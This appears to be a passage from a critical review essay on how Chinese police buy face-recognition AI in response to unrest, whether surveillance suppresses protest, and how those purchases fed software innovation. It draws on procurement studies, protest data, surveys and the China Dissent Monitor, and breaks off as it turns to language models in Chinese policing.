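The four economists collected 2,997,105 contracts from 2013 to 2019 from the Ministry of Finance's procurement database. To find the AI purchases, they listed 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition software and looked up which contracts those firms had won. They found 28,023 contracts with what they call public security buyers, which include police departments, border control, "stability maintenance" offices and the "smart city" units of local government. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. Most firms on the list won no public security contracts, while the 1,095 that did won an average of about 26.

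For unrest they used the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), a project that runs software over the world's news to record who did what, where and when. They found 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020: protests, public demands such as calls for a change of policy, and threats such as calls for a boycott. They then counted contracts and events in each quarter for each prefecture, the tier of government between the province and the county. Reported unrest is very unevenly spread. The average is 2.4 events per prefecture and quarter, but the standard deviation is 18.5. (That average implies a total of nearly 20,000 events, about twice the stated figure, and the article does not explain the difference.)

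They measure innovation by counting the software products that firms registered with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as Chinese firms are required to do. A neural network classified each product's intended customer as government, commercial or unclear, with a median accuracy of 72 percent.

### Unrest and purchases

The basic analysis compares each prefecture with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When unrest rises by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rise by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Converted with the article's standard deviations, that is about 0.7 more contracts for 18.5 more events, or one contract for every 27 events. The estimate hardly changes after controlling for income, population, government revenue or the AI the police already own. Purchases are only slightly higher in the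 quarters before unrest, jump in the quarter after it and then fade, so the police seem to be reacting to events rather than preparing for them.

Another factor could still drive both unrest and police purchases. A factory closure, for example, might bring workers onto the streets and also make the city government nervous enough to spend more on police, whether or not anyone protests. The economists therefore also used the weather as an instrument.

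Weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest in their data, presumably because on most days nobody in a given city is ready to protest, whatever the weather. They therefore used unrest elsewhere in China as a sign that people were inclined to protest that day. On such days, a thunderstorm can prevent a protest in one city while protests go ahead in others. They started with 18 weather measurements from 260 stations, along with the interactions of these measurements with each other and with unrest elsewhere. They then selected among these variables with a LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero. Thunder on days of unrest elsewhere received the most weight. Summed over a quarter, the selected variables predict how much unrest each city should have had because of its weather. A one-standard-deviation increase in this weather-driven unrest raises police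 purchases by 0.38 standard deviations.

To check whether the weather affects purchases directly, the economists reran the selection of weather variables without unrest elsewhere, and none predicted purchases. If storms affected police budgets directly, the effect should have shown up on quiet days too, so this is good evidence, though not proof, that they don't.

The estimate of 0.38 is probably too high. The procedure splits the data at random, chooses the weather variables in one part and applies them to the rest, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The estimate therefore depends on the seed, a number that fixes the random split. The published estimates all use seed 1, but Beraja and colleagues report in a footnote that the median over the first 100 seeds is 0.24. That is close to the 0.20 from the simple comparison, so little remains of the gap between the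 two methods that they try to explain elsewhere in the article. The direction of the effect looks reliable, because a simpler set of weather variables and two other estimators also gave positive results, all between about 0.20 and 0.40.

Other changes in police forces also suggest that they intended to use the AI they bought. After unrest, they bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images needed for face recognition. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs.

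A 2024 study reached a similar conclusion with different data. It combined records of local spending on digital surveillance in Anhui, Gansu, Hebei, Yunnan, Beijing and Tianjin with data on protests that other researchers had identified from social media posts. Places with more protest spent more on surveillance. The protesters' demands made no significant difference, but violent protests led to significantly more spending than peaceful ones. Local officials seem to respond more to disorder than to protesters' grievances.

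The 2024 study also criticises *AI-tocracy* for defining public security contracts too broadly, because police departments buy office supplies, hire assistants and repair buildings. Beraja and colleagues counted only contracts won by face-recognition firms, which weakens this objection. But their list of firms includes hardware manufacturers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts counted as AI may have been for ordinary cameras.

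### Why officials say they buy

ChinaFile, an online magazine, took a less statistical approach, analysing some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, many with long annexes in which officials justify their requests. It found that the number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, and that in 2019 alone authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of the national total, bought surveillance equipment. The phrase "human face" appeared in one notice of an awarded contract in 2009 and in about 470 in 2019.

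Fear of unrest is easy to find in these documents. Officials in many places copied the same warning that people now cross jurisdictions to "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". In 2019, officials in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, planned 300 face-recognition cameras at sites including kindergartens and a martial arts gym. They hoped for a breakthrough in "the difficult problem of how to control people". A Communist Party commission in a district of Hangzhou bought a system that can hold 999 blacklists, each with its own alarm threshold. One city in Gansu wanted to analyse "key persons", including people who petition the government, drug addicts and former prisoners.

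Other purchases had little to do with politics. Raoyang county in Hebei spent more than 191 million renminbi, apparently to stop a gang stealing oil and gas. Many offices were also carrying out orders from Beijing, which launched the surveillance campaigns Safe Cities in 2003, Skynet in 2005, Smart Cities in 2012 and Sharp Eyes in 2015. Contracts mentioning Sharp Eyes totaled more than 14 billion renminbi, or 2.1 billion dollars, between 2016 and 2020. Beijing did not always provide funding. A feasibility study for Shawan county in Xinjiang suggested saving money on street lights by attaching them to the camera posts, which could also carry advertising screens, as ChinaFile reports.

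These campaigns complicate the statistical result because they reached different regions at different times, so removing changes common to the whole country does not fully remove their influence. If Beijing sent equipment first to the most restless cities, unrest and purchases would rise together even if local police had not reacted to the unrest. The weather instrument helps because planners did not schedule campaigns according to the weather. Most plausibly, China would have built up its surveillance even without the unrest, but unrest affected where and when the police bought more of it.

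### Purchases and later unrest

Because restless cities buy more AI, Beraja and colleagues do not simply compare unrest in cities with more and less of it. Instead they ask whether weather that favours protest leads to less protest in cities where the police already own more face recognition. Leaving out the control variables, they estimate

$$u_{it} = a_i + b_t + \beta_1 S_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 W_{it} S_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

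Here $u$ is unrest, $S$ is the stock of face-recognition contracts that the police had accumulated by the previous quarter, and $W$ is the unrest that the weather predicts, all in standard deviations. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest in a city with an average stock of contracts, and a negative $\beta_3$ means that this effect is smaller where the stock is larger. The estimates are 0.92 for $\beta_2$ and −0.23 for $\beta_3$, so an additional standard deviation of contracts reduces the effect by about a quarter.

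The table shows $\beta_3$ for this stock and for other quantities the economists substituted for it. The estimates control only for income unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Quantity combined with protest-prone weather | Estimate of $\beta_3$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| Police AI, all controls | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| Police AI together with cameras | −0.57 | 0.23 |
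| AI bought by other public bodies | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The bottom two rows are placebo tests. AI in hospitals, schools and public banks doesn't appear to go with calmer streets the way AI in police stations does, though it should if the calm simply came from having a modern, well-run city government. Earlier unrest by itself doesn't weaken the effect of the weather either, though it should if arrests after that unrest had left fewer people to protest. The economists also found no clear pattern in the promotion prospects of local leaders, who might suppress protest by many means to advance their careers. The estimate was still −0.27 after allowing for police hiring.

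Even so, the evidence for suppression is thin. The baseline estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent range runs from roughly zero to −0.45, or from no effect to a halving. Controlling for population makes the estimate somewhat larger and significant at the 5 percent level. The comparison with AI in other public bodies is also inconclusive. The two estimates differ by 0.18, and if they were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.12, too large to rule out that the two effects are the same.

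Unrest responds less to the weather where police have more AI, but it is barely lower in average weather. An additional standard deviation of police AI is then associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about one fewer event every seven quarters, and the difference is indistinguishable from zero with all the controls included. Places with more of both AI and cameras have more unrest in average weather, perhaps only because police buy where there is trouble. The claim that police AI suppresses unrest therefore rests entirely on how unrest in cities responds to the weather.

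Cities may also respond to the weather differently for reasons unrelated to AI. The control variables allow for different amounts of unrest in rich and poor cities in each quarter, but not for a thunderstorm having a larger effect in a poor city than in a rich one. If protesters in large, wealthy cities are less easily put off by rain, and the police there own more AI, the estimated effect of AI would include a difference that existed before the police bought it.

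The police may also have bought other things at the same time. One possibility is systems for monitoring grid workers, whom Chinese cities employ to watch over a few hundred households each, settle disputes and report trouble. Many grid workers used to skip their rounds, so local governments now track them by GPS and make them upload live photographs from their patrols. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from the Population Studies and Training Center, reports on a study of 51,611 procurement contracts by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University. Zhang found that protests fell significantly in cities that adopted these systems, and that monitoring citizens and monitoring grid workers can each reduce protest independently. In a city that buys both, part of any fall in protest could therefore come from supervising grid workers rather than from face recognition.

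If the effect is real, its cause is still unclear. People may have stayed at home because they were afraid, or the police may have found the organisers first. The difference matters a great deal in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, where fear alone can make a ruler less safe. Researchers have since looked for the effect more directly, for example by counting cameras in street-view images, but their findings are inconsistent. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* attributes this partly to studies treating visible cameras and systems that identify people as the same thing.

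### Protests that never reach the news

A more basic problem with the unrest data is that Chinese protests seldom make the news. In *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, Göbel and Steinhardt (2022) collected 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016 from several kinds of source. Social media posts covered 93 percent of them. Domestic news covered 39, and English-language international news covered 25 (less than 1 percent). These three cities have more journalists than most of China, so coverage elsewhere is probably worse. The odds of appearing in international media were also about 14 times as high for protests with at least 500 participants as for smaller ones.

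Beraja and colleagues respond to part of this objection. They argue that Chinese censors do not generally target reports of local unrest, that protests, demands and threats give similar results even though some are more sensitive than others, and that their counts resemble those from sources such as Radio Free Asia. The last point is not very reassuring, because two news-based sources can agree while missing the same small protests.

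The news picks out large and violent protests, and violence raised spending most in the 2024 study. So the 0.20 may be about right for serious disturbances but too high for a typical protest of thirty people outside a developer's office. If the news instead missed protests at random, the estimated police response would mostly be too small. The missing protests are a bigger problem for the estimate of suppression. If face recognition led organisers to hold smaller and quieter protests, the news would miss many of them, and the data would show a fall in unrest even if the number of protests had stayed the same.

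News data also cast some doubt on the weather instrument. Göbel and Steinhardt found that rain reduces the number of protests recorded on social media but has no detectable effect on the number in the news. They had few news reports, so they could have missed an effect, and *AI-tocracy* uses many weather variables besides rain. But if weather has only a weak influence on whether a protest reaches the news, there was little relationship for the LASSO regression to detect.

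Better records exist, but collecting them is risky and their funding is uncertain. Most of the social media data came from two activists, Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, who documented more than 70,000 protests before their arrest in June 2016. The China Dissent Monitor has logged more than 10,000 since 2022, but The Strategist reported that cuts to American grants could close it.

### Contracts and software

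To test whether repression also leads to innovation, Beraja and colleagues tracked firms after their first politically motivated contract, defined as a public security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than expected from their earlier output and from other firms over the same period, an increase of 48.6 percent. Their output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

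Winning any government contract during unrest might help a firm, for instance through political connections. The economists therefore also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest.

| Additional software products after two years | All | Government | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a police contract | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| The same, with unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
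| Police contract compared with another public contract | 9.8 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| The same, allowing for firm size and contract value | 4.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

None of the figures in the bottom row is statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists object that controlling for a contract's value removes one of the ways it helps a firm. This is reasonable if the question is whether police money matters, but less so if the question is whether police contracts offer something other contracts lack, such as access to millions of labelled faces. When they define restless places by predicted unrest, the same comparison gives 4.1 products in total, which is statistically significant. The estimates have also changed between versions. *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that the 2021 working paper put the gain at about 3 government and 4 commercial products.

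The commercial products matter most for the argument because they suggest that dual-use technology carries over from policing to the market. Firms may reuse what they learn from police data in products for shops or offices. The sorting of software by customer was 72 percent accurate, so the split between government and commercial products is rough, though the economists counted a product as commercial only if its description clearly pointed to a commercial use.

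Firms with politically motivated contracts were also more likely to start exporting, by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points, than firms that had won other public contracts in places with unrest. Only 1 percent of firms with politically motivated contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. The estimated increase can exceed that share because the regression gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few large companies probably account for most of the increase. The data contain just 176 export deals. The same economists later studied who buys these systems abroad.

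Beraja and colleagues found no sign that contract winners gained at the expense of other firms, but one of their results is odd. Firms without any government contract, based in cities that had experienced unrest, produced 24 more products over the following two years, more than twice the effect of winning a police contract. A spillover can hardly be larger than the direct effect, and a likelier explanation is that protest and software production both increase in fast-growing cities. The main estimates are less exposed to this problem because firms often sell to police elsewhere, and those estimates hold up when the economists exclude contracts from a firm's home prefecture.

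"Innovation" here means new products, not scientific advances. The results hold when the economists count only first releases and major upgrades, or only software that recognises faces in video, which is technically harder. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of quality, and the economists concede that the products are "generally examples of micro-inventions rather than macro-inventions". Chinese firms held the top four places in an accuracy test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is stronger evidence that they had reached the frontier but does not show that police contracts were the reason.

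The link between police contracts and commercial software does not depend on autocracy either. Contracts issued after quiet quarters led to about as much commercial software as those issued after unrest, so a firm benefits from an order whatever its motive. The economists compare their findings with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and with Israeli military technology. Autocracies may differ from other states in how much they want to buy for political control, but a study of one country cannot show whether they do.

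Their conclusion is more cautious than the article's title. They do not believe that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)", or that its AI industry is "primarily rooted in political repression". They acknowledge that they observe only the timing of a contract, not the political motive behind it. They also write that the cycle is not inevitable, because entrepreneurs who fear that the state will seize their companies have less reason to innovate. In an interview for Laursen's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* (2023), Noam Yuchtman, one of the four, added that talented people may leave autocracies and that work on repression may crowd out other technologies. He said it was an open question whether progress in face recognition spreads to other kinds of AI. The study cannot answer that question because it includes only face-recognition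 firms.

### What procurement records miss

A tender describes what an office wants, which may differ from what it gets. In 2017 a district police bureau in Harbin asked for software to predict which residents might turn to terrorism, but the notice does not show that any vendor could supply it. *AI-tocracy* avoids this problem by using signed contracts, but these do not show whether the police installed a system properly or used it much. Counting contracts also gives a system for 30 million people the same weight as a small upgrade.

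Many surveillance systems do not work together. ChinaFile found more than 8,500 state and party bodies among the buyers in roughly 22,000 award notices. Even the best tracking system could lose a person who crossed a county line. Officials knew this, and notices mentioning shared video platforms became more common every year up to 2019. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that her organisation had documented purchases of such equipment but knew much less about whether the integration had happened.

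Some purchases never appear in the procurement records. ChinaFile collected few notices from Xinjiang, the region with the most intrusive surveillance in China, and concluded that officials had probably removed some and never posted others. In Beraja and colleagues' data, the regional government issued almost 40 percent of Xinjiang's public security AI contracts, which the main analysis leaves out because it covers only prefectures. Their software results change little when Xinjiang is excluded. But if officials elsewhere hide purchases when they are most worried about unrest, the study will understate how strongly the police respond to it.

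The police can also get access to cameras without buying any. Shawan county planned a platform to bring in video from hotels, internet cafes, petrol stations, schools and shops, and authorities in Beijing and several provinces sought similar systems. A study of technology contracts would also miss neighbourhood agents, because local governments recruit them through job advertisements. Fieldwork in Shaanxi in 2023 for Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* found many of these agents, in red armbands, still at work.

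Tracing a single arrest back to a purchase is even harder. In February 2020, police detained the lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had not used a mobile phone in that time, though he sometimes went out to eat and exercise. Face recognition may have led police to him, but ChinaFile could not establish whether it did. Wang compared finding such proof to looking for a needle in the sea.

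Procurement records may be even less informative about language models than about face recognition. There are military tenders from 2025 for tools built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out that such documents show stated adoption, not routine use. Face recognition requires cameras, which someone has to buy and install, whereas an office that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on computers it already owns may leave no procurement record.

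## Field studies of whether surveillance reduces protest

*AI-tocracy* found only weak evidence that police AI reduces unrest. Other researchers, nearly all of them studying China, have looked at arrests, the placement of individual cameras and what people think of being watched.

### More arrests, less welfare

Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, divides the people who dislike a regime into radicals and moderates. Radicals are few, but they organise protests and make them more likely to succeed. The ruler would like to arrest only the radicals, but he can't identify them because frightened citizens hide their views. He therefore spends money on pensions, clinics and other benefits for everyone. This doesn't win over the radicals, but it dissuades enough moderates from protesting.

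When surveillance lets the police identify radicals, arresting them takes fewer resources than keeping the whole population content. Better information should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare, leaving even obedient citizens worse off. Some earlier scholars had hoped that autocrats who knew more about public grievances would instead make more concessions.

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafes and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase, known as the 3111 Initiative, added street cameras. It reached about 50 counties in 2008, another 130 in 2010 and 470 more in 2012.

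This staggered roll-out allows a difference-in-differences comparison between counties that had a system and counties that did not yet have one. For the first phase, Xu used a list of about 40 prefectures, out of some 320, that had won ministry awards for completing their systems. Xu counted political prisoners using a US congressional commission's database, which has 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017.

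| Outcome | System | Estimated effect | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | Databases and scanners | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Political prisoners per county and year | Street cameras | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang | Street cameras | +0.109 | +0.042 |
| Welfare spending per county | Databases and scanners | −31 million yuan | – |
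| Agricultural spending per county | Databases and scanners | −10 million yuan | – |
| Hospital beds | Street cameras | −2.4% | – |
| Grain harvest | Street cameras | −4.7% | – |

The lower estimates come from a model that controls for the previous year's value of the outcome, in case places that already repressed more also got the system sooner. If one of the two models is correct, the true effect should lie between their estimates. A third method, which weights the comparison counties so that their earlier spending matches that of the counties with the system, gives a 6.9 percent rise in security spending. The spending figures exclude most of the cost of Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid, so the rise isn't just the cost of the equipment.

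The average county had 0.13 political prisoners a year, so an extra 0.095 is a large proportional increase. It amounts to about 60 more detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The real number is presumably higher, since the database contains only cases that human rights groups heard about.

Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with the system than in counties without it, though it did not fall. Xu argues that police budgets did not simply crowd out other spending, because the combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending. But the system had no clear effect on education spending, school enrolment or the number of welfare centres, so the evidence for a general retreat from public goods is patchy.

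The harvest results are harder to accept. Xu uses crops as a proxy for government support to farming, and rightly argues that city cameras could hardly have made rural spending more efficient. But it is hard to see why cameras would reduce the grain harvest by almost 5 percent. A simpler explanation is that the pilot counties were losing farmland to towns faster than other counties. If so, urban growth could also explain some of the rise in arrests, although the number of prisoners had followed almost the same trend in both groups before the last wave of cameras.

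The spending result has a similar weakness. A prefecture that wins an award for its police computers may have an ambitious police chief who would have obtained a bigger budget anyway. Spending in the two groups moved roughly in parallel before 2006, which counts against this explanation, but the data end in 2007 and cover only two years after completion.

More importantly for this section, Xu did not measure protest. One would expect arrests to rise whether surveillance finds dangerous organisers or mostly produces suspects. Xu partly addresses this by showing that arrests still rise after excluding the roughly one-tenth of cases that involved online activity. By 2017 the gap in prisoners between pilot and other counties had closed. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or dissidents may have learned to avoid the cameras, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

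The Golden Shield consisted mostly of databases, scanners and ordinary cameras, and face recognition was added late. Xu's results therefore describe what happens when a state identifies its opponents, whatever the means. Xu's other example involved no AI. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela, which still held elections, identified several million voters who had tried to remove him and circulated their names through the bureaucracy in a simple software program. Those voters' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

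### Cameras on the street

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, is an attempt to separate the effect of visible cameras from that of face recognition. Visible cameras may make people hold back or move out of view, while face recognition helps the police stop organisers early.

One study used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations in China. It then matched the cameras to 136,330 protests with known coordinates and to each city's purchases of face recognition. Cities with more face-recognition capacity had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were also dense. Camera density alone was not reliably related to the number of protests in a city.

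The street-level data suggest that cameras moved some protests rather than preventing them. Protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, and there were signs of extra protests between 200 and 400 metres away. Beyond that, cameras made no difference. If a crowd gathers two streets away from a government office instead of in front of it, there are fewer protests near the office, but the city's total stays the same.

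These are associations, and cities did not acquire face recognition at random. A city that buys a lot of it may also have more money, more grid workers and more diligent censors, any of which could reduce protest or keep it out of the data. Other biases would make surveillance look less effective than it is. *AI-tocracy* found that cities with more unrest buy more surveillance, and police presumably put cameras where crowds tend to gather. Finding fewer protests despite these biases is somewhat reassuring evidence that surveillance does reduce protest.

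The evidence is also strongest for cameras, where the effect is smallest. Only the camera evidence compares neighboring blocks, which holds constant much that differs between cities. The larger effect, for face recognition, is estimated from city-level data, which has many more possible explanations.

Zhaowen Guo's research, described in her Just Tech essay, also suggests that cameras do little by themselves. In her statistical analysis, both neighbourhood agents and digital surveillance are associated with fewer protests, but only a larger number of agents makes a complaint less likely to turn into unrest. Unlike a camera, an agent can promise a resident that someone will deal with the problem, or warn him what will happen if he makes trouble. Many neighbourhoods start agents on ten points a month and cut their pay as they lose points. Agents lose one point for failing to visit a person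 on the watch list, and two to five for failing to settle complaints and head off collective action.

### Crime and public support

Surveillance could also reduce protest by making a government more popular. Police use the same cameras against thieves, and most people never expect to become dissidents but do worry about being robbed.

In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied cameras and crime in Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019. Since cities with more crime may install more cameras, they used the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers as an instrument. Cities with such firms installed more cameras, supposedly for reasons unrelated to crime. Crime fell considerably faster in cities with denser camera networks, and the fall was larger for crimes committed in public view, as expected if the cameras were responsible. Residents were also more satisfied with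 the government, felt safer and worked longer hours.

The instrument is plausible, but cities that make electronics may also be richer or growing faster, so crime might have fallen there anyway. Ma and colleagues put the cost of preventing one crime at about $6,373 and consider that highly cost-effective. Their estimate leaves out the harm the same cameras do to people the police watch for political reasons.

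The gain in perceived safety differs between locals and migrants. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (2025) combined procurement records for 2013–2017 with a national household survey. Among locals, perceived safety was 0.2 units higher on the survey's scale where camera spending per head was 10 percent higher. Migrants from other parts of China felt safer only if they also had social ties, and ties to neighbours helped more than ties to people far away. According to Guo, local governments employ agents specifically to monitor migrants, so migrants may have more reason to question whether the cameras are there to protect them.

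The formal models mostly hold people's satisfaction with their government fixed. If surveillance does raise it, then in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, catching thieves would raise $p$, the chance that the ruler really is popular, and protest could fall without anyone being afraid.

Guo found that officials encourage this view of surveillance by presenting cameras as a way to care for the elderly, settle disputes fairly and uphold authority. In her survey experiment, reading a government message about protecting the elderly and children raised support for surveillance by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. It also raised support for patrols by human agents, which the message did not mention. Many of her respondents knew that the state could misuse their data but thought it would happen to somebody else. About 46 percent had no interest in petitions or protests, and the survey included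 few people from regions such as Xinjiang.

### When people object

In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) tested how thinking about political misuse affects support for surveillance, using two online experiments with 2,133 Chinese internet users in the spring of 2023. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps catch criminals and control epidemics. Of three randomly chosen groups, one also read that the state collects data on citizens' daily behaviour, another that it uses surveillance to suppress dissent, and the third read both. The examples of suppression came from Chinese state media and included local officials who used cameras to watch property owners campaigning for their rights. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

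| Type of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading about both motives | Change relative to average support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.13 | −4.0% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.18 | −5.4% |
| Tracking of phone location | 2.7 | −0.32 | −11.6% |
| Analysis of messages, searches and purchases on phones | 2.2 | −0.28 | −12.6% |

Chen and Zhan conclude that there is a "resistance threshold" beyond which surveillance provokes opposition. The second column shows this threshold between cameras and phones, but reading about repression did not move any type of surveillance across it. The type of surveillance affected support far more than information about its purpose did. Public cameras remained popular among people who had just read that officials use them against campaigners. Average support for location tracking stayed slightly above the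 midpoint of 2.5, and support for phone analysis was below it from the start.

Opposing something in a questionnaire is also very different from protesting against it. Respondents were about thirty years old on average and had signed up with survey companies, which paid them 5 yuan (about 70 US cents). The experiment measures their first reaction to a paragraph, not what they would think after years of living with the system.

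Fear could also distort the results, probably by making the effect look smaller. Someone who has just read that the state punishes dissent has an extra reason to tick "support". Chen and Zhan tried to adjust for this by measuring how often each person skipped political questions compared with harmless ones, and their results barely changed. That measure misses people who answer every question but lie. Party members reacted less strongly than others to learning that the state monitors citizens, but more strongly to learning that it represses them.

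The kinds of surveillance that people dislike are useful to the police. Officers in a southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan in 2022 that they had come to prefer phone location data because it was convenient and accurate. They could get it with the city's permission, whereas data from the messaging app WeChat required provincial approval. A government that wants to keep the goodwill it earns with street cameras therefore has a reason not to publicize its phone tracking. Xu makes a related point about arrests. If repression is hard to see, citizens are less likely to hide their views, and the ruler keeps learning from what they say.

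Carrozza and colleagues suspect that technological control can cause discontent, because citizens who notice censorship and monitoring lose trust in institutions. Research links lower trust to more protest. In the camera studies, however, satisfaction rose with the number of cameras. Both could be right if people judge cameras at junctions differently from deleted posts or monitored phones, as Chen and Zhan's results suggest they do.

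The effects of surveillance on behaviour may also fade. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) uses two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with two national surveys. New surveillance at first made people considerably more compliant with everyday rules, but the effect faded as they got used to being watched and revised their view of the risk of disobeying. Reinforcing the system did not restore the effect. The gap in arrests that Xu found also disappeared within about five years of the last wave of cameras. A study that covers only the first year or two of a system could therefore overstate its lasting effect.

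### Protests that happened anyway

The main evidence against the claim that surveillance reduces protest is that people in heavily monitored countries keep protesting. For China, the usual source is the China Dissent Monitor, run by the American organisation Freedom House, which collects reports of protests from the news, civil society groups and Chinese social media. It recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44 percent (*China Dissent Monitor 2025*, 2026).

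The count has since dropped. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) gives 846 events for the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, gives 948 for the third quarter, still a third fewer than a year earlier. Neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall proves whether surveillance reduces protest.

Suppose that $G$ protests would take place without surveillance, that surveillance prevents a share $s$ of them, and that the monitor detects a share $d$ of the rest. The published count is then

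$$C = d\,(1-s)\,G$$

Only $C$ is known. The 44 percent rise could mean that surveillance did nothing and grievances grew by 44 percent. But if grievances doubled and detection stayed the same, the share of protests that went ahead must have fallen by 28 percent (1.44 / 2 = 0.72), and surveillance would have become much more effective during a year of record protest. If grievances grew by only 20 percent, surveillance would have become less effective. The published counts fit all three cases equally well.

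Grievances probably did grow. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Freedom House recorded 60 percent more protests over unpaid wages than a year earlier, which it attributes to a slowing economy and more firms that cannot pay. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 percent of all recorded protests and homeowners 27 percent. Most of these people want their wages or a fair maintenance fee. They are not the organised opponents whom the ruler in Xu's model fears most, so their protests could increase even if surveillance of political organisers is very effective.

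The fall in 2026 probably has more to do with $d$. In February the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to take down or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. If detection had also halved, actual protests would have risen by about 10 percent, since 0.55 divided by 0.5 is 1.1. But many protests leave more than one post, so detection should have fallen by less than half. If it fell by only 30 percent, protests fell by about 21 percent. A similar campaign in early 2024 may have held down that year's count and so exaggerated the rise in 2025.

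Individual uprisings avoid the counting problem, because nobody doubts that they happened. In October 2022, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing. The next month, people in cities across China held up blank sheets of paper to protest against pandemic lockdowns, and some criticised the political system. These White Paper protests took place in one of the world's most heavily surveilled countries, when health codes gave the state unusual control over people's movements.

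The protests were decentralised, so the police had no central group of organisers to arrest beforehand, and a blank sheet contained no words for a censor to filter. If face recognition works mainly by identifying organisers early, as the street-view researchers argue, it should be worst at preventing protests like these. Surveillance was also one of the protesters' grievances. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of pandemic rules, though economic strain was also pushing it to relax them. It also detained or pressured some participants, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. Nationwide protest was therefore possible under mass surveillance, but it is unknown how many smaller attempts the police had stopped in earlier years.

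The evidence from Iran fits less well with the view that surveillance deters dissent. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept appearing in public without the required covering. Identifying offenders helps the state only if it can punish them, which becomes harder as more women disobey.

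In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since 1979. Iran had set up its cameras to detect uncovered hair, not to find people planning a march, so their failure to prevent the uprising is little evidence about face recognition aimed at organisers. It does count against Xu's further claim that rulers with good surveillance can deal with threats early and need less violence against crowds. Iran's rulers had the cameras and still relied on live ammunition and foreign militias.

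## Language models in Chinese policing and the military

Face recognition and ordinary cameras help police establish who was where. The systems that Chinese police have been buying since about 2024 also describe what people are doing, and officers can search those descriptions in plain language. The armed forces are trying out language models for translation, intelligence and command. Most of the evidence comes from tenders, patents, trade fairs and interviews with suppliers, so researchers know much more about what officials want than about how well the systems work.

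### Cameras with text search

*China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times report, draws on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. Authorities installed most of the current cameras in the mid-2010s, and many now need replacing. In 2024, amid a rise in street violence, the minister of public security told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predicting trouble. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, told Olcott that the old network was poor at working out the intentions of people the police were not already watching.

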